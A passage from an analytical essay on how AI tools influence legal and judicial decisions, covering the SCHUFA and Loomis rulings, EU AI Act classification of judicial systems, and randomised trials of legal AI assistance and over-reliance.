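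Framing the question is the easiest stage to overlook because nobody seems to be deciding anything yet. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that a system's authority often begins before any final decision, because the system helps define what the decision is about. For example, it turns a person's need into a predicted cost and risk into a probability. Ji focuses on the people affected, such as students choosing a career, but the problem is even harder in legal work. If a model's list of possible claims omits misrepresentation, the lawyer may never think to plead it. To guard against such omissions, she would have to read the documents before asking the model or compare its answer with an independent checklist.

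Much the same happens when a model chooses the authorities. A lawyer may read all ten cases on its list carefully and still have no reason to suspect that it omitted an eleventh. In the trailer example, a conscientious lawyer relying on a model's search that missed the rules on equipment leases might wrongly have told the haulage company to stop paying. She might have found those rules by running her own search, but not by reading the model's results more closely.

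Prediction gets most of the attention, though it is probably the easiest stage to test, because the output is one number and a lawyer can write down her own estimate before seeing it.

Drafting is harder to separate from deciding, because a draft judgment needs an outcome. A judge who asks for a draft before making up her mind receives a proposed result and reasons for it. To reach the opposite result, she has to write the reasons herself, so agreeing is much less work even if she has doubts. If she decides first and gives the model the result, its output can't change who wins, but it can still change the reasons, which matter to the loser's appeal and, in a common law country, to later litigants.

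There may be little left to decide by the time someone signs. A judge or lawyer may be free to reject the conclusion, yet find that every document in front of her supports it, because the same system chose the issues, found the cases and wrote the draft. Applying the test only to the signature would usually classify this use as advisory. The test needs to be applied to each stage, by asking whether a different output there would have changed the final decision.

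One objection is that this test would also treat lawyers' ordinary reliance on textbooks, search engines and junior colleagues' memos as handing over decisions. A partner who signs a junior's memo unread has no independent basis for the decision either, so by this test the junior made it, which seems right. Delegation isn't always wrong, and law firms could hardly function without it. But the partner knows roughly what she has delegated and can ask the junior what he left out, while a lawyer who asks a model for a list of issues may not realise that she has delegated anything.

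### When a score is itself the decision

Courts and legislators have had to draw a similar line, at first mainly for scores. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions when a contract requires them, when legislation authorises them with safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule easily by having an employee approve every output.

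The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) made that harder. The case is usually known as SCHUFA, after a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A lender turned down a woman after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also told her that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

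The court rejected this claim that the system only advises. It held that "decision" is broad enough to cover calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. As for the effect on the woman, the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The court concluded that if a score plays a "determining role" in this way, producing it is already a decision under Article 22 and is unlawful unless an exception applies.

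The court's main reason was practical. If the score were only a preparatory step, the agency would have made no decision and so would not owe the borrower an explanation. The bank would owe her one but couldn't give it, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

The SCHUFA test is how much a score actually influences the decision. The banks' formal power to lend to someone with a bad score didn't matter, because they hardly ever used it. But the evidence for this was thin. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court relied on the referring court's description of how strongly lenders draw on scores. The court set no threshold, so it is unclear what would follow if banks overrode one low score in five. It didn't examine whether the lenders had independent grounds for their refusals. The ruling also makes the legal status of a vendor's product depend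 on its customers' habits, which the vendor may not know.

It is uncertain how far the SCHUFA ruling applies to legal work. An insurer that pays for employees' lawsuits might buy a score for each claim from a software company and refuse funding whenever the score is low. This would closely resemble the arrangement in SCHUFA, with three parties and a score that determines the outcome. But the court had no doubt that a credit score evaluates a person, whereas a forecast of a lawsuit arguably evaluates a case. If a law firm runs the model itself, there are only two parties, and the gap in legal protection that worried the court is smaller. Article 22 would not protect the company that lost its contract dispute in any case, because the GDPR protects only natural persons.

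### Scores that may inform a sentence

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned a sentence that was, at least in form, the trial judge's own decision. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a statistical tool that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten by comparing a defendant with similar offenders. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

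The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score may help a judge assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community, but it may not be the "determinative" factor. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The report must carry written warnings about the tool, including one that its scores describe groups of offenders, not individuals.

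As written, this comes close to the two-part test. A score is determinative if the result depends on it, and the other factors supply the independent basis. But the evidence the court accepted is questionable. At a later hearing, the trial judge said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same". He was defending his own sentence, and at the original hearing he had named the score among his reasons. The Supreme Court nevertheless concluded that he had given it "little or no weight".

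The requirement of independent support is also easy to meet. Loomis faced up to seventeen and a half years and received eleven, six in confinement and five under supervision. The seriousness of his crimes and his record could presumably have justified a somewhat shorter or longer sentence just as well. A judge could break the rule by adding or subtracting a year or two within that range because of a score, and still write an opinion in which the other factors appear to justify the sentence.

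Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the limit in a separate opinion, writing that judges may "consider" a score, meaning observe and weigh it, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it. But a judge who weighs a score must sometimes reach a different result because of it, or there would be no reason to include it in the report. The majority expected this, since it approved using scores to identify low-risk offenders who could be diverted from prison. It is hard to see how a score can do that without sometimes settling whether someone goes to prison. Christopher Slobogin, a law professor quoted in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, said that, all else being equal, a high score will make a defendant much less likely to avoid incarceration.

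The better reading of *Loomis* is probably that a score may settle a close decision if the judge already has enough other support for it. The court's conditions include no way to check whether judges keep to that. According to the opinion, Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases. Counting how often judges disagree with it, ideally with their own assessments recorded before they see the score, would reveal more than their written reasons do.

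A judge also needs some idea of how a tool works to know when not to follow it. Justice Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. She would have required judges to evaluate the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. The warnings alert judges that a score may be wrong, but don't help them identify which defendants have been scored wrongly.

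### The EU AI Act and what a tool is for

The EU's AI Act applies mainly before a judge opens the software. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which under point 8(a) of Annex III include those intended to assist a judicial authority in researching and interpreting facts and law, or in applying the law to a set of facts. The same point covers systems intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes purely administrative work such as anonymising judgments.

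The high-risk category covers systems that "assist" judges, so a vendor can't avoid it by promising that its product only advises them. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), issued for consultation in May, state explicitly that human involvement doesn't by itself change a system's classification. A provider therefore can't make its system low-risk by requiring someone to approve the output.

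Article 6(3) then exempts systems that should have little influence on a decision. It covers systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, improve work a person has already completed, check for departures from past patterns of decisions, or only prepare for an assessment. They are exempt because, according to recital 53, they do not affect the substance, and therefore the outcome, of a decision. The European Commission says that general background information can count as preparation, but a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case cannot, because it plays a "decisive role". None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people.

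The draft's examples fall at different stages of a judge's work:

| Stage | Outside the category or exempt | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Sorting claims by type; building a chronology from the evidence | Recommending whether a claim is admissible |
| Choosing authorities | Searching case law by keyword or in ordinary language | Selecting precedents to fit the facts and suggesting how they apply |
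| Drafting | Polishing the style of a finished judgment | Writing the reasons or the decision, even in small claims |

Most of this matches the counterfactual test well. The Commission's draft also treats modules that together influence a decision as a single system, so a vendor can't split a judgment-writing tool into a harmless search engine and text editor. One example is a tool for repetitive cases that extracts the facts, finds similar decisions and proposes wording based on their outcomes. The extraction step could be exempt on its own, but not as part of this tool.

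The Commission's reasoning is again weakest on the earliest stages. It reasons that a tool that reconstructs a timeline from the evidence only organises material and draws no conclusions. But a timeline that omits one telephone call can change what a judge believes happened, and she may have no reason to look for the missing call. The Commission also treats summaries unevenly. In one paragraph it considers identifying the relevant legal aspects of a source and summarising it likely to be high-risk, but in a later example it exempts a case-law database that summarises decisions and search results. Either tool could mislead a judge who reads only the summary.

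The classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, not on the system's formal authority or actual influence. The provider assesses this itself before selling the system. This has an advantage over SCHUFA and *Loomis*, because regulators can act without first watching judges at work or asking what influenced them. But a system can be high-risk even if every judge who uses it ignores its output, and a general chatbot may fall outside the category even if a judge pastes in a case file and adopts the answer. The Act partly addresses the chatbot case through Article 25, which gives the provider's duties to an organisation that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. It is much less clear whether one judge's private use of a chatbot would count.

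Article 14 adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override an output. This is closer to the second half of the test, the ability to resist, but a court could satisfy the duty with a judge who can override the system and never does. Gultekin-Várkonyi (2026), in *Why Avoid Generative Legal AI Systems*, warns that both this duty and the protection in Article 22 of the GDPR risk remaining "largely formal" unless people can meaningfully scrutinise the output. She argues that fluent drafts with invented authorities make such scrutiny harder because they hide how the system arrived at its answer and encourage professionals to defer to it.

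None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The new date for Annex III systems is 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The postponement covers both the classification rules in Article 6 and the oversight duty in Article 14. Article 22 of the GDPR, however, has applied since 2018.

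### Why most lawyers' tools fall outside

In *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems*, Gültekin-Várkonyi (2025) expected legal AI systems to be high-risk in general, though her main examples involve courts. The Commission's draft is narrower. Parties and their lawyers do not act on behalf of a judicial authority, so the software they use to prepare a case is outside point 8(a), however much it influences them. If a claimant's lawyer and the arbitrator used the same model on the same dispute, only the arbitrator's use would be of the kind that point 8(a) covers. A court-appointed expert may also count as acting on the court's behalf, but an expert hired by a party does not.

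The distinction has a reasonable basis. A judge exercises public power over people who didn't choose her, whereas a client can change lawyers. A lawyer's mistake in court also has to get past an opponent with a strong incentive to expose it, and then past the judge. These checks work when a brief cites an invented case, but they don't protect the client with the 35,000 offer. A settlement ends the dispute before a judge sees it, and the opponent has no reason to point out that the client is accepting too little. If the lawyer has no estimate of her own and passes on the model's 60 percent, the model has decided the case. Neither *Loomis* nor the high-risk rules would apply to that advice, and Article 22 probably wouldn't either, so the client's protection comes mainly from the lawyer's professional duties.

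## Does a model's help improve legal work?

The case for advisory use assumes that practitioners do better work with a model than without one. A randomised trial can test this because chance determines who gets the model, so a difference in results is probably due to the model. Comparing lawyers who already use AI with non-users can't test it, because the users may also be younger, keener or busier. Researchers have run several randomised trials on legal work since 2022. Most of the participants were law students, but the largest trial involved more than 1,500 serving judges.

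### Faster work, with little gain in quality

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports a trial run in the summer of 2023 with sixty students at the University of Minnesota Law School. Each student did four tasks from a junior lawyer's work, some with GPT-4, the best general model then available, and some without. The students first had several hours of training in using GPT-4, and the graders did not know which tasks each student had done with it.

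| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 (4-point scale) | Change in time |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit) | +0.17 | −24.1% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32.1% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21.1% |
| Client memo | −0.07 | −11.8% |

A B+ is about 0.3 points above a B on an American grading scale, so even the gain on the contract was less than one step. The model's help saved the least time on the client memo, the task closest to the advice letter in the appeal example, and the memos written with it were very slightly worse.

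Where GPT-4 improved quality, it helped the weaker students most, but it saved strong and weak students about the same amount of time. An earlier exam experiment had a similar result. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 improved students' answers to simple multiple-choice questions but not to complex essay questions, and that its effect depended heavily on the student's initial ability.

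Before they saw their grades, the students in the 2023 trial also guessed correctly which tasks GPT-4 had helped with most. Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that lawyers could use such tools selectively. That seems fair, but it is much harder to tell which clause of a particular contract a model got wrong than to know that the model is generally good at contracts.

In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested an older and narrower tool. In early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, they asked 206 students from nine US law schools to read three real complaints and answer questions about them. Some questions had a definite answer, such as which state a debt collector's address was in. Others asked for an opinion on whether the plaintiff should win. One group saw a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint. Another saw the complaint with some words shaded, with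 darker shading for words that had more influence on the model's summary. A third group had both aids and a fourth had neither.

Students with only the shading finished in under 16 minutes on average, 30 percent less time than students without AI, who took over 22 minutes. The summary alone saved no time, and students with both aids were slower than those with only the shading. All four groups answered between 85 and 88 percent of the factual questions correctly, and neither aid shifted their opinions on who should win.

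Nielsen and colleagues couldn't establish why the shading worked. One possible reason is that it kept students reading the original text, where the answers were, whereas one sentence can hardly answer detailed questions about a long complaint. If so, a lawyer may gain more from a tool that points to passages than from one that replaces them.

Nielsen and colleagues used only complaints whose AI summaries two attorneys had both judged fit to publish (58 out of 100), so the students never had to work with a bad summary. Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool, also employed two of the paper's four authors, although the agreement between the institutions guaranteed academic freedom.

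### Better analysis and more inventions

By 2024 developers had two promising remedies for models that invent cases and facts: retrieval-augmented generation, and reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) tested Vincent AI, a legal research product that retrieves sources, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on six legal tasks. The participants were 127 students at Minnesota and Michigan, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*.

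Both tools saved time on five of the six tasks. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports savings of 14 to 37 percent for Vincent AI and 12 to 28 percent for o1-preview. This time the quality of the work also improved, except on a non-disclosure agreement, the only task that involved drafting a deal rather than arguing a dispute.

LawNext also reports productivity gains of up to 115 percent with Vincent AI and 140 percent with o1-preview. Speed explains only part of these gains, because finishing in 28 percent less time means getting only 39 percent more done. The rest must come from higher grades, presumably because the measure divides quality by time. The percentages call for some caution, since a memo that scores twice as many points isn't obviously worth twice as much to a client.

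Schwarcz and colleagues found that o1-preview deepened the students' analysis. Vincent AI mostly made their work clearer and better organised, according to BABL AI's *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed*. Students with Vincent AI made about as many factual errors as students with no AI, while o1-preview led to more hallucinations than Vincent AI did. The evidence on accuracy more broadly was mixed, with a clear gain only when students used o1-preview to analyse a single document they already had.

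So the tool that deepened the analysis also made more things up. Whether the deeper analysis is worth the extra fabrications depends on whether someone checks the work before it is used, which an overall grade doesn't take into account. A supervising partner who checks every citation might well prefer the deeper memo even with an invented case in it, but a lawyer who files the memo's argument the same afternoon should probably prefer the shallower one.

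### Taking the model away

A student who writes a better memo with a model may have understood the law better, or may have understood it less and submitted the model's work. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (Bednar, Cleveland and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities by removing the model halfway through the trial. The researchers preregistered their prediction that students who had relied on AI at the start would struggle without it.

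About 100 second- and third-year students at Minnesota took part in autumn 2025. The subject was one that few of them could have known, servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that follow an object from one owner to the next. The work had four stages, which Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes in detail:

1. Students had 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo setting out the legal rule and its exceptions. Half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half worked without AI.
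2. Everyone answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, with neither AI nor the sources.
3. Everyone had 60 minutes to write a second memo, applying the rule to a client's situation. Nobody could use AI, but students could consult their own first memo.
4. Everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

In the American Arbitration Association's May 2026 interview *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, co-author Daniel Schwarcz explains that students in the AI group had to upload the sources and ask the AI for a synthesis. They then had to read the sources themselves, check the answer against them and ask follow-up questions about anything unclear.

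According to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, the AI group's first memos were 50 to 70 percent better, a far larger gain than GPT-4 had produced two years earlier. Surprisingly, the students who had used the model still wrote better memos than those who had not when it was taken away in the third stage.

Schwarcz attributes this to a better understanding of the rule, which students gained with Gemini's help and carried into the next task. His evidence is that the advantage disappears after controlling for the quality of the first memo. But it would also disappear if the AI group had simply started the third stage with better notes. Students could no longer use Gemini at that stage, but they still had the memo they had written with its help.

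The multiple-choice test distinguishes better between the two explanations because students took it without notes. The AI group showed no loss of comprehension on this test, contrary to the prediction, although six questions measure comprehension only roughly. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that careful use of a model over an afternoon did not harm students' understanding, but weaker evidence that it improved their legal reasoning.

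Critics also asked whether the unaided group had enough time. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026), a reader suggested that students who had to read the sources and write a memo in 75 minutes could not absorb the material properly. Schwarcz replied that the packet was only 12 pages, that he and his colleagues had tested the limit beforehand, and that the unaided students used 69 of the 75 minutes on average. He conceded that nobody knows how they divided that time between reading and writing. If writing left them too little time to read, the model may have helped mainly by freeing time for reading. That would still be useful to a busy lawyer, but she would lose the benefit if she spent that time on another client.

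### When the model revises a finished draft

The results differed in the last stage, where students with weak memos improved them using Gemini, while students with strong memos tended to make theirs worse. Bednar and colleagues had expected the weak memos to improve more, but had not expected the strong ones to get worse.

Schwarcz offers an explanation that he calls speculation. The students were at the end of a three-hour experiment, with 20 minutes left and money depending on their grades. A model that polishes a text can change a few words in ways that blur a careful distinction, and a tired writer misses the change because she reads the sentence as she meant it. Such a change can be serious in legal writing, where an exception that applies "only if" a buyer knew of a restriction is a different rule from one that applies "particularly where" the buyer knew.

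Part of the pattern may also be regression to the mean, which would occur without AI. Suppose a memo deserves 80 points and a generous grader gives it 86. If the student changes nothing and another grader marks it, it will probably score closer to 80 and seem to have got worse. Similarly, a memo graded too harshly will probably seem to improve. A second group that revised without AI would have shown how large this effect was, but every student in the trial revised with Gemini. Gemini may plausibly have made strong drafts worse, and that risk is worth guarding against, but the trial doesn't establish how much of the decline it caused.

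Whether AI help hurts strong performers depends on the model and the task. Schwarcz says that GPT-4 hurt some of the stronger students in his early exam experiment, but that o1-preview and Vincent AI later helped strong students too. He suspects that the trouble in 2025 came from the task, which was to quickly revise something the writer had already thought through.

### Who should go first?

The Minnesota trial is weak evidence against forming one's own view before consulting a model. The model helped most when it went first and did some harm when it came last, but Bednar and colleagues did not test the two orders on the same task. The first and last stages also differed in the kind of work, the time allowed and how tired the students were.

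The students who began with Gemini could judge its work independently because they had all five sources, totaling fewer than 5,000 words, and were told to read them. They could discover that the model had misread a case or skipped an exception. A lawyer researching the trailer lease has no such packet, and checking the sources the model cites won't reveal the ones it missed. The good result from starting with the model therefore applies when a person reads a closed set of documents, such as a contract and its amendments, and may not extend to open-ended research.

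In the revision stage, the students had an even better basis for resisting the model because they had just written the memo themselves, but they lacked time. A lawyer's independent view protects her only if she can compare it with the model's version line by line, and 20 minutes at the end of a long session may not be enough for that.

Students also used the output differently at each stage. At the start, they had to turn it into a memo and later apply it on their own. At the end, it was replacement text for finished work, and accepting it took less effort than defending the original. Students could instead ask the model for a list of weaknesses and make the changes by hand. The trial didn't test this, so its value is a guess, but it would at least stop the model from rewording sentences that nobody had asked it to change.

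In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz advises using AI only where one can assess and explain its reasoning, confining it to narrow, well-defined parts of a project, and limiting its use when tired or close to a deadline. This is sensible but hard for a lawyer with forty files to follow, because she most wants help the evening before a filing, when she is least able to check it.

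### Judges in Pakistan

The largest trial, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), took place in working courts rather than a classroom. The researchers built a chatbot called JudgeGPT with Pakistan's judiciary and tested it on 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total. These judges decide 115 cases a month on average, in a country with fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. JudgeGPT used retrieval-augmented generation, combining a model from the GPT-4 family with a collection of about 129,000 judgments and statutes. Its answers cited their sources in footnotes that the judge could open.

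The study randomly assigned the judges to three groups. The first, with 1,197 judges, received JudgeGPT and a course on using it, which consisted of six evening lectures with practical assignments. The course taught judges to check citations against the sources and warned them that open-ended legal questions are especially likely to produce hallucinations. The second group, of 180 judges, received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology. The remaining 182 judges took the general course but did not receive JudgeGPT. The first group was much larger because the judicial academy wanted as many judges as possible to receive both the tool and the course on using it.

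The targeted course greatly increased judges' use of the tool. Forty weeks after getting access, judges who had taken it had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts. Judges who had the same tool but took the general course had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50.

Judges with targeted training also asked JudgeGPT to improve or summarise a text more often than the second group did, and asked it open questions less often. The training had steered them towards improving and summarising texts, which are easier uses to check. A judge can see whether a clearer version of her own paragraph still means what she intended, but to check an answer about the law she has to look it up.

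The chat logs also provide rare evidence of how much work judges delegate to JudgeGPT. In nearly 60 percent of prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept or procedure. In about a fifth, they seemed to have already reached a conclusion and wanted help wording it. In another fifth, they came closer to delegating the decision itself, asking JudgeGPT to assess the right outcome, supply the reasoning, or write an order with little input from them.

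Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges did not appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker. That describes most prompts reasonably well, but one in five prompts concerned the work that the public appoints judges to do, which is a lot. The logs don't record what judges did with the answers. A judge who asks for the right outcome may want a challenge to a view she has already formed, or she may copy the answer into the judgment. Answers to requests for information can also influence the outcome.

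### More cases closed

The main result is that courts resolved more cases. Pakistan publishes its court statistics by district and year, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues could not directly compare the trained judges' output with the other judges'. Instead, they calculated the share of each district's judges who had received JudgeGPT and the targeted course in the first wave, in March 2024. They then tested whether districts with a larger share saw a larger change in resolved cases in 2024, compared with 2021 to 2023. This method controls for permanent differences between districts and nationwide changes in a given year.

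A district with every judge in the first wave would resolve an estimated 9,239 more cases a year. No district came near having all its judges in the first wave. The median district had about 20 percent, which implies 0.2 × 9,239, or 1,848 more cases a year. That is 6.3 percent of the roughly 29,200 cases the average district resolves annually.

The 6.3 percent increase is supposed to come from only a fifth of the judges, so each of them would have to resolve about 32 percent more cases. For a judge who decides 115 cases a month, that is roughly eight more every week. Over their first forty weeks, the trained judges sent JudgeGPT about five prompts a week, and it is difficult to see how five prompts could help a judge resolve eight extra cases. The effect might have spread to judges without the tool, but Mehmood and colleagues looked for such spillovers and found no sign of them.

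Something other than the chatbot may account for part of the increase. The order in which participating judges trained was random, but participation was voluntary, so the number who signed up in each district was not random. Courts with many keen judges might have sped up anyway. However, the districts looked similar before the trial, and the estimated effects for the earlier years were small.

The course may also have had an effect of its own. It offered certificates and, for the most engaged 1 percent of judges, an invitation to a symposium in Zurich. The control group's general course was meant to account for this, but that group took it only in early 2025, after the period the court statistics cover. The 6.3 percent estimate therefore covers the tool and the course together, compared mostly with judges who had neither. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that JudgeGPT saves the courts about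 $38.50 for every dollar spent on it, but that figure depends on the same estimate.

The trial remains the best evidence that a chatbot can be useful in a working court. Its findings on use are reliable because the platform recorded use directly, but the size of the gain in resolved cases is much less certain.

### Did the judges decide correctly?

Resolving more cases is an improvement only if the decisions are at least as good. Mehmood and colleagues checked this in two ways, first by counting appeals. On average, about 19 of every 1,000 resolved cases led to an appeal, and the rate fell by less than 1 percent in districts where more judges had been trained. The decline is too uncertain to count as an improvement, but there is no sign of a surge in appeals.

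But appeals are a poor measure of error. About 98 percent of decisions are never appealed, and whether a losing party appeals depends on money, patience and legal advice as well as on whether the judge was wrong. A tenant who loses a case she should have won may move out instead of appealing. A fluently written judgment could even hide a mistake by persuading the loser that an appeal is hopeless.

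A flat appeal rate could also hide a rise in appeals among difficult cases if the extra cases were simple, uncontested ones that nobody would appeal. Those cases alone would have lowered the rate by about 6 percent. Reversals by a higher court would be better evidence, but Mehmood and colleagues expect these to take several years.

For the second check, the judges submitted judgments they had written before and after the trial, and a GPT model compared pairs by the same judge for clarity, presentation of the facts, legal reasoning and overall quality. It rated the later judgment higher in about 59 percent of pairs from judges given JudgeGPT and targeted training, and in 42 percent of pairs from the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who assessed a sample agreed with the model about 71 percent of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. However, the improvement was only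 weakly significant, and one of the statistical tests could not rule out no improvement.

A grader who reads only the judgment can't tell whether it is correct. If a judge believed the wrong witness in a land dispute, the judgment will contain a clear account of the wrong facts, followed by sound reasoning from them. A detection program also classified text from judges with JudgeGPT as AI-generated more often, so some of the apparent improvement may be polish. To measure correctness, researchers could give the same case files to experienced judges who don't know the original outcome and count how often they disagree with it. That would be slow and expensive, and even experienced judges disagree about hard cases.

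### From trial conditions to practice

All the trials except the Pakistani one used students. Schwarcz would like to test experienced attorneys but says he can't afford to pay 100 of them for three hours. He expects them to gain more than students do, because senior lawyers already spend much of their time reading other people's drafts and spotting what is missing. He may be right, but there is little evidence from practitioners. Nielsen and colleagues mention a field study in which 202 legal professionals reported being more productive with a language model. They also mention an earlier test, with only two people, in which shading cut the time for a review task from 148 to 83 seconds.

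The models tested, GPT-4, o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are also well behind the systems that lead the legal research benchmarks in late 2026. The gains in quality grew from one Minnesota trial to the next as the models improved, and they have probably grown since. The effect on strong drafts is harder to guess. A better model should spoil fewer of them, but its bad changes may be more difficult to notice.

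Trial tasks are more structured than real ones. A partner who wants a memo rarely supplies all the sources and divides the job into stages, and Schwarcz thinks this structure may be one reason the AI group did so well. Another reader on Leiter Reports distinguished applying a legal framework that has already been specified from working out what a situation calls for, as when counselling a client in an emotionally and strategically difficult matter. The trials mostly test the first skill. Deciding whether the company in the appeal example should fight a supplier it still needs is closer to the second.

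No trial lasted long enough to show how years of assistance affect a lawyer's skills, a concern Buchanan and Headrick raised in 1970. Schwarcz still bans AI in his first-year classes because of this concern, despite encouraging results with older students.

The trials also provide little evidence about whether people exercised their own judgement. Someone could earn a high grade for an AI-assisted memo by thinking carefully or by copying. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a trial based on debt cases in Los Angeles, both accuracy and speed rose, but accuracy can improve because people adopt a good model's answers without assessing them. Nielsen and colleagues came closest to measuring judgement by asking students which party should win and recording whether they scrolled to the end of the complaint, but they had filtered out the bad summaries beforehand. Researchers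 have to include wrong answers in a trial to find out whether lawyers or judges would notice them.

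## Do practitioners rely on the advice too much, and how much checking is enough?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without weighing it properly. It may lead people to act on wrong advice or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have found this tendency in aviation and medical diagnosis, but its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. Results from those fields are therefore only a rough guide to how lawyers and judges behave, and far fewer studies have tested lawyers and judges directly.

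### Measuring reliance

A lawyer over-relies on a model when she accepts a wrong recommendation on a question she would have answered correctly without it. Counting every wrong answer she accepts overstates the harm, because she would have got some of those questions wrong anyway. Researchers estimate over-reliance by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model and comparing the two groups' answers.

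Suppose each group answers the same 100 questions, and the model is right on 90 of them.

| | Correct where the model is right (90 questions) | Correct where the model is wrong (10 questions) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| With the model | 85 | 5 | 90 |

The model's help added 13 correct answers on the questions it got right, which is the benefit of appropriate reliance. On the ten questions it got wrong, the aided group made five errors and the unaided group made two, so over-reliance accounts for three errors.

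Overall accuracy rose by ten points even though the aided group did worse on the questions the model got wrong. A group that copied every one of the model's answers would also have scored 90, so the overall score can't be used to distinguish copying from judgement.

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) proposes measuring lawyers' reliance by how often they accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. In the example these rates are 94 percent and 50 percent, while for the copiers they would be 100 percent and zero. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, considers the catch rate more important and found no body of evidence on it for legal AI. A trial with debt cases comes closest to providing such evidence.

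### Debt cases in Los Angeles

If a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask the court for a default judgment, a win without a contest. Only 6 percent of defendants respond in debt collection cases at the Los Angeles County Superior Court, so there is usually no opponent to point out a flaw in the claim. Court staff have to look for flaws instead. They review up to 30,000 requests a year, with an average of about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements per case.

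In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues at Stanford first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. Three law students checked each file against detailed guidelines, and the majority answer counted as correct. In 4 percent of cases they found a defect that should have barred judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10 percent, an inconsistency should have reduced the amount, and in 32 percent the plaintiff should have had to correct the papers first. Staff were approving almost every request before any model advised them. The court had rejected none of the 92 cases that the researchers had sampled from the requests, though six contained a defect that should have barred judgment.

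Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that assesses each requirement separately. One requirement, for example, is that the plaintiff sued within four years of the debtor's last payment. The assistant works in four steps:

1. Software converts the file, about 55 pages on average, into text and fetches the pages that seem most relevant.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, picks out quotations and tables that bear on the requirement.
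3. Ordinary software looks for each passage in the original file, replaces the model's version with the exact text, and discards anything it can't find.
4. The model writes "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and an explanation that cites the remaining passages. The reviewer can open the original page with the passage highlighted.

The software verifies the quotations before the model writes its answer, so an invented quotation should not reach the reviewer as evidence. The model can still misinterpret a genuine quotation or never receive the relevant page.

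In the trial, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then each reviewed twelve cases, with or without the assistant, with up to ten minutes per case. The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, a relative gain of 6.0 percent, and cut the time per requirement by 25.9 percent, but students' confidence hardly changed.

| Requirement | Student alone | Model alone | Student with model |
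|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

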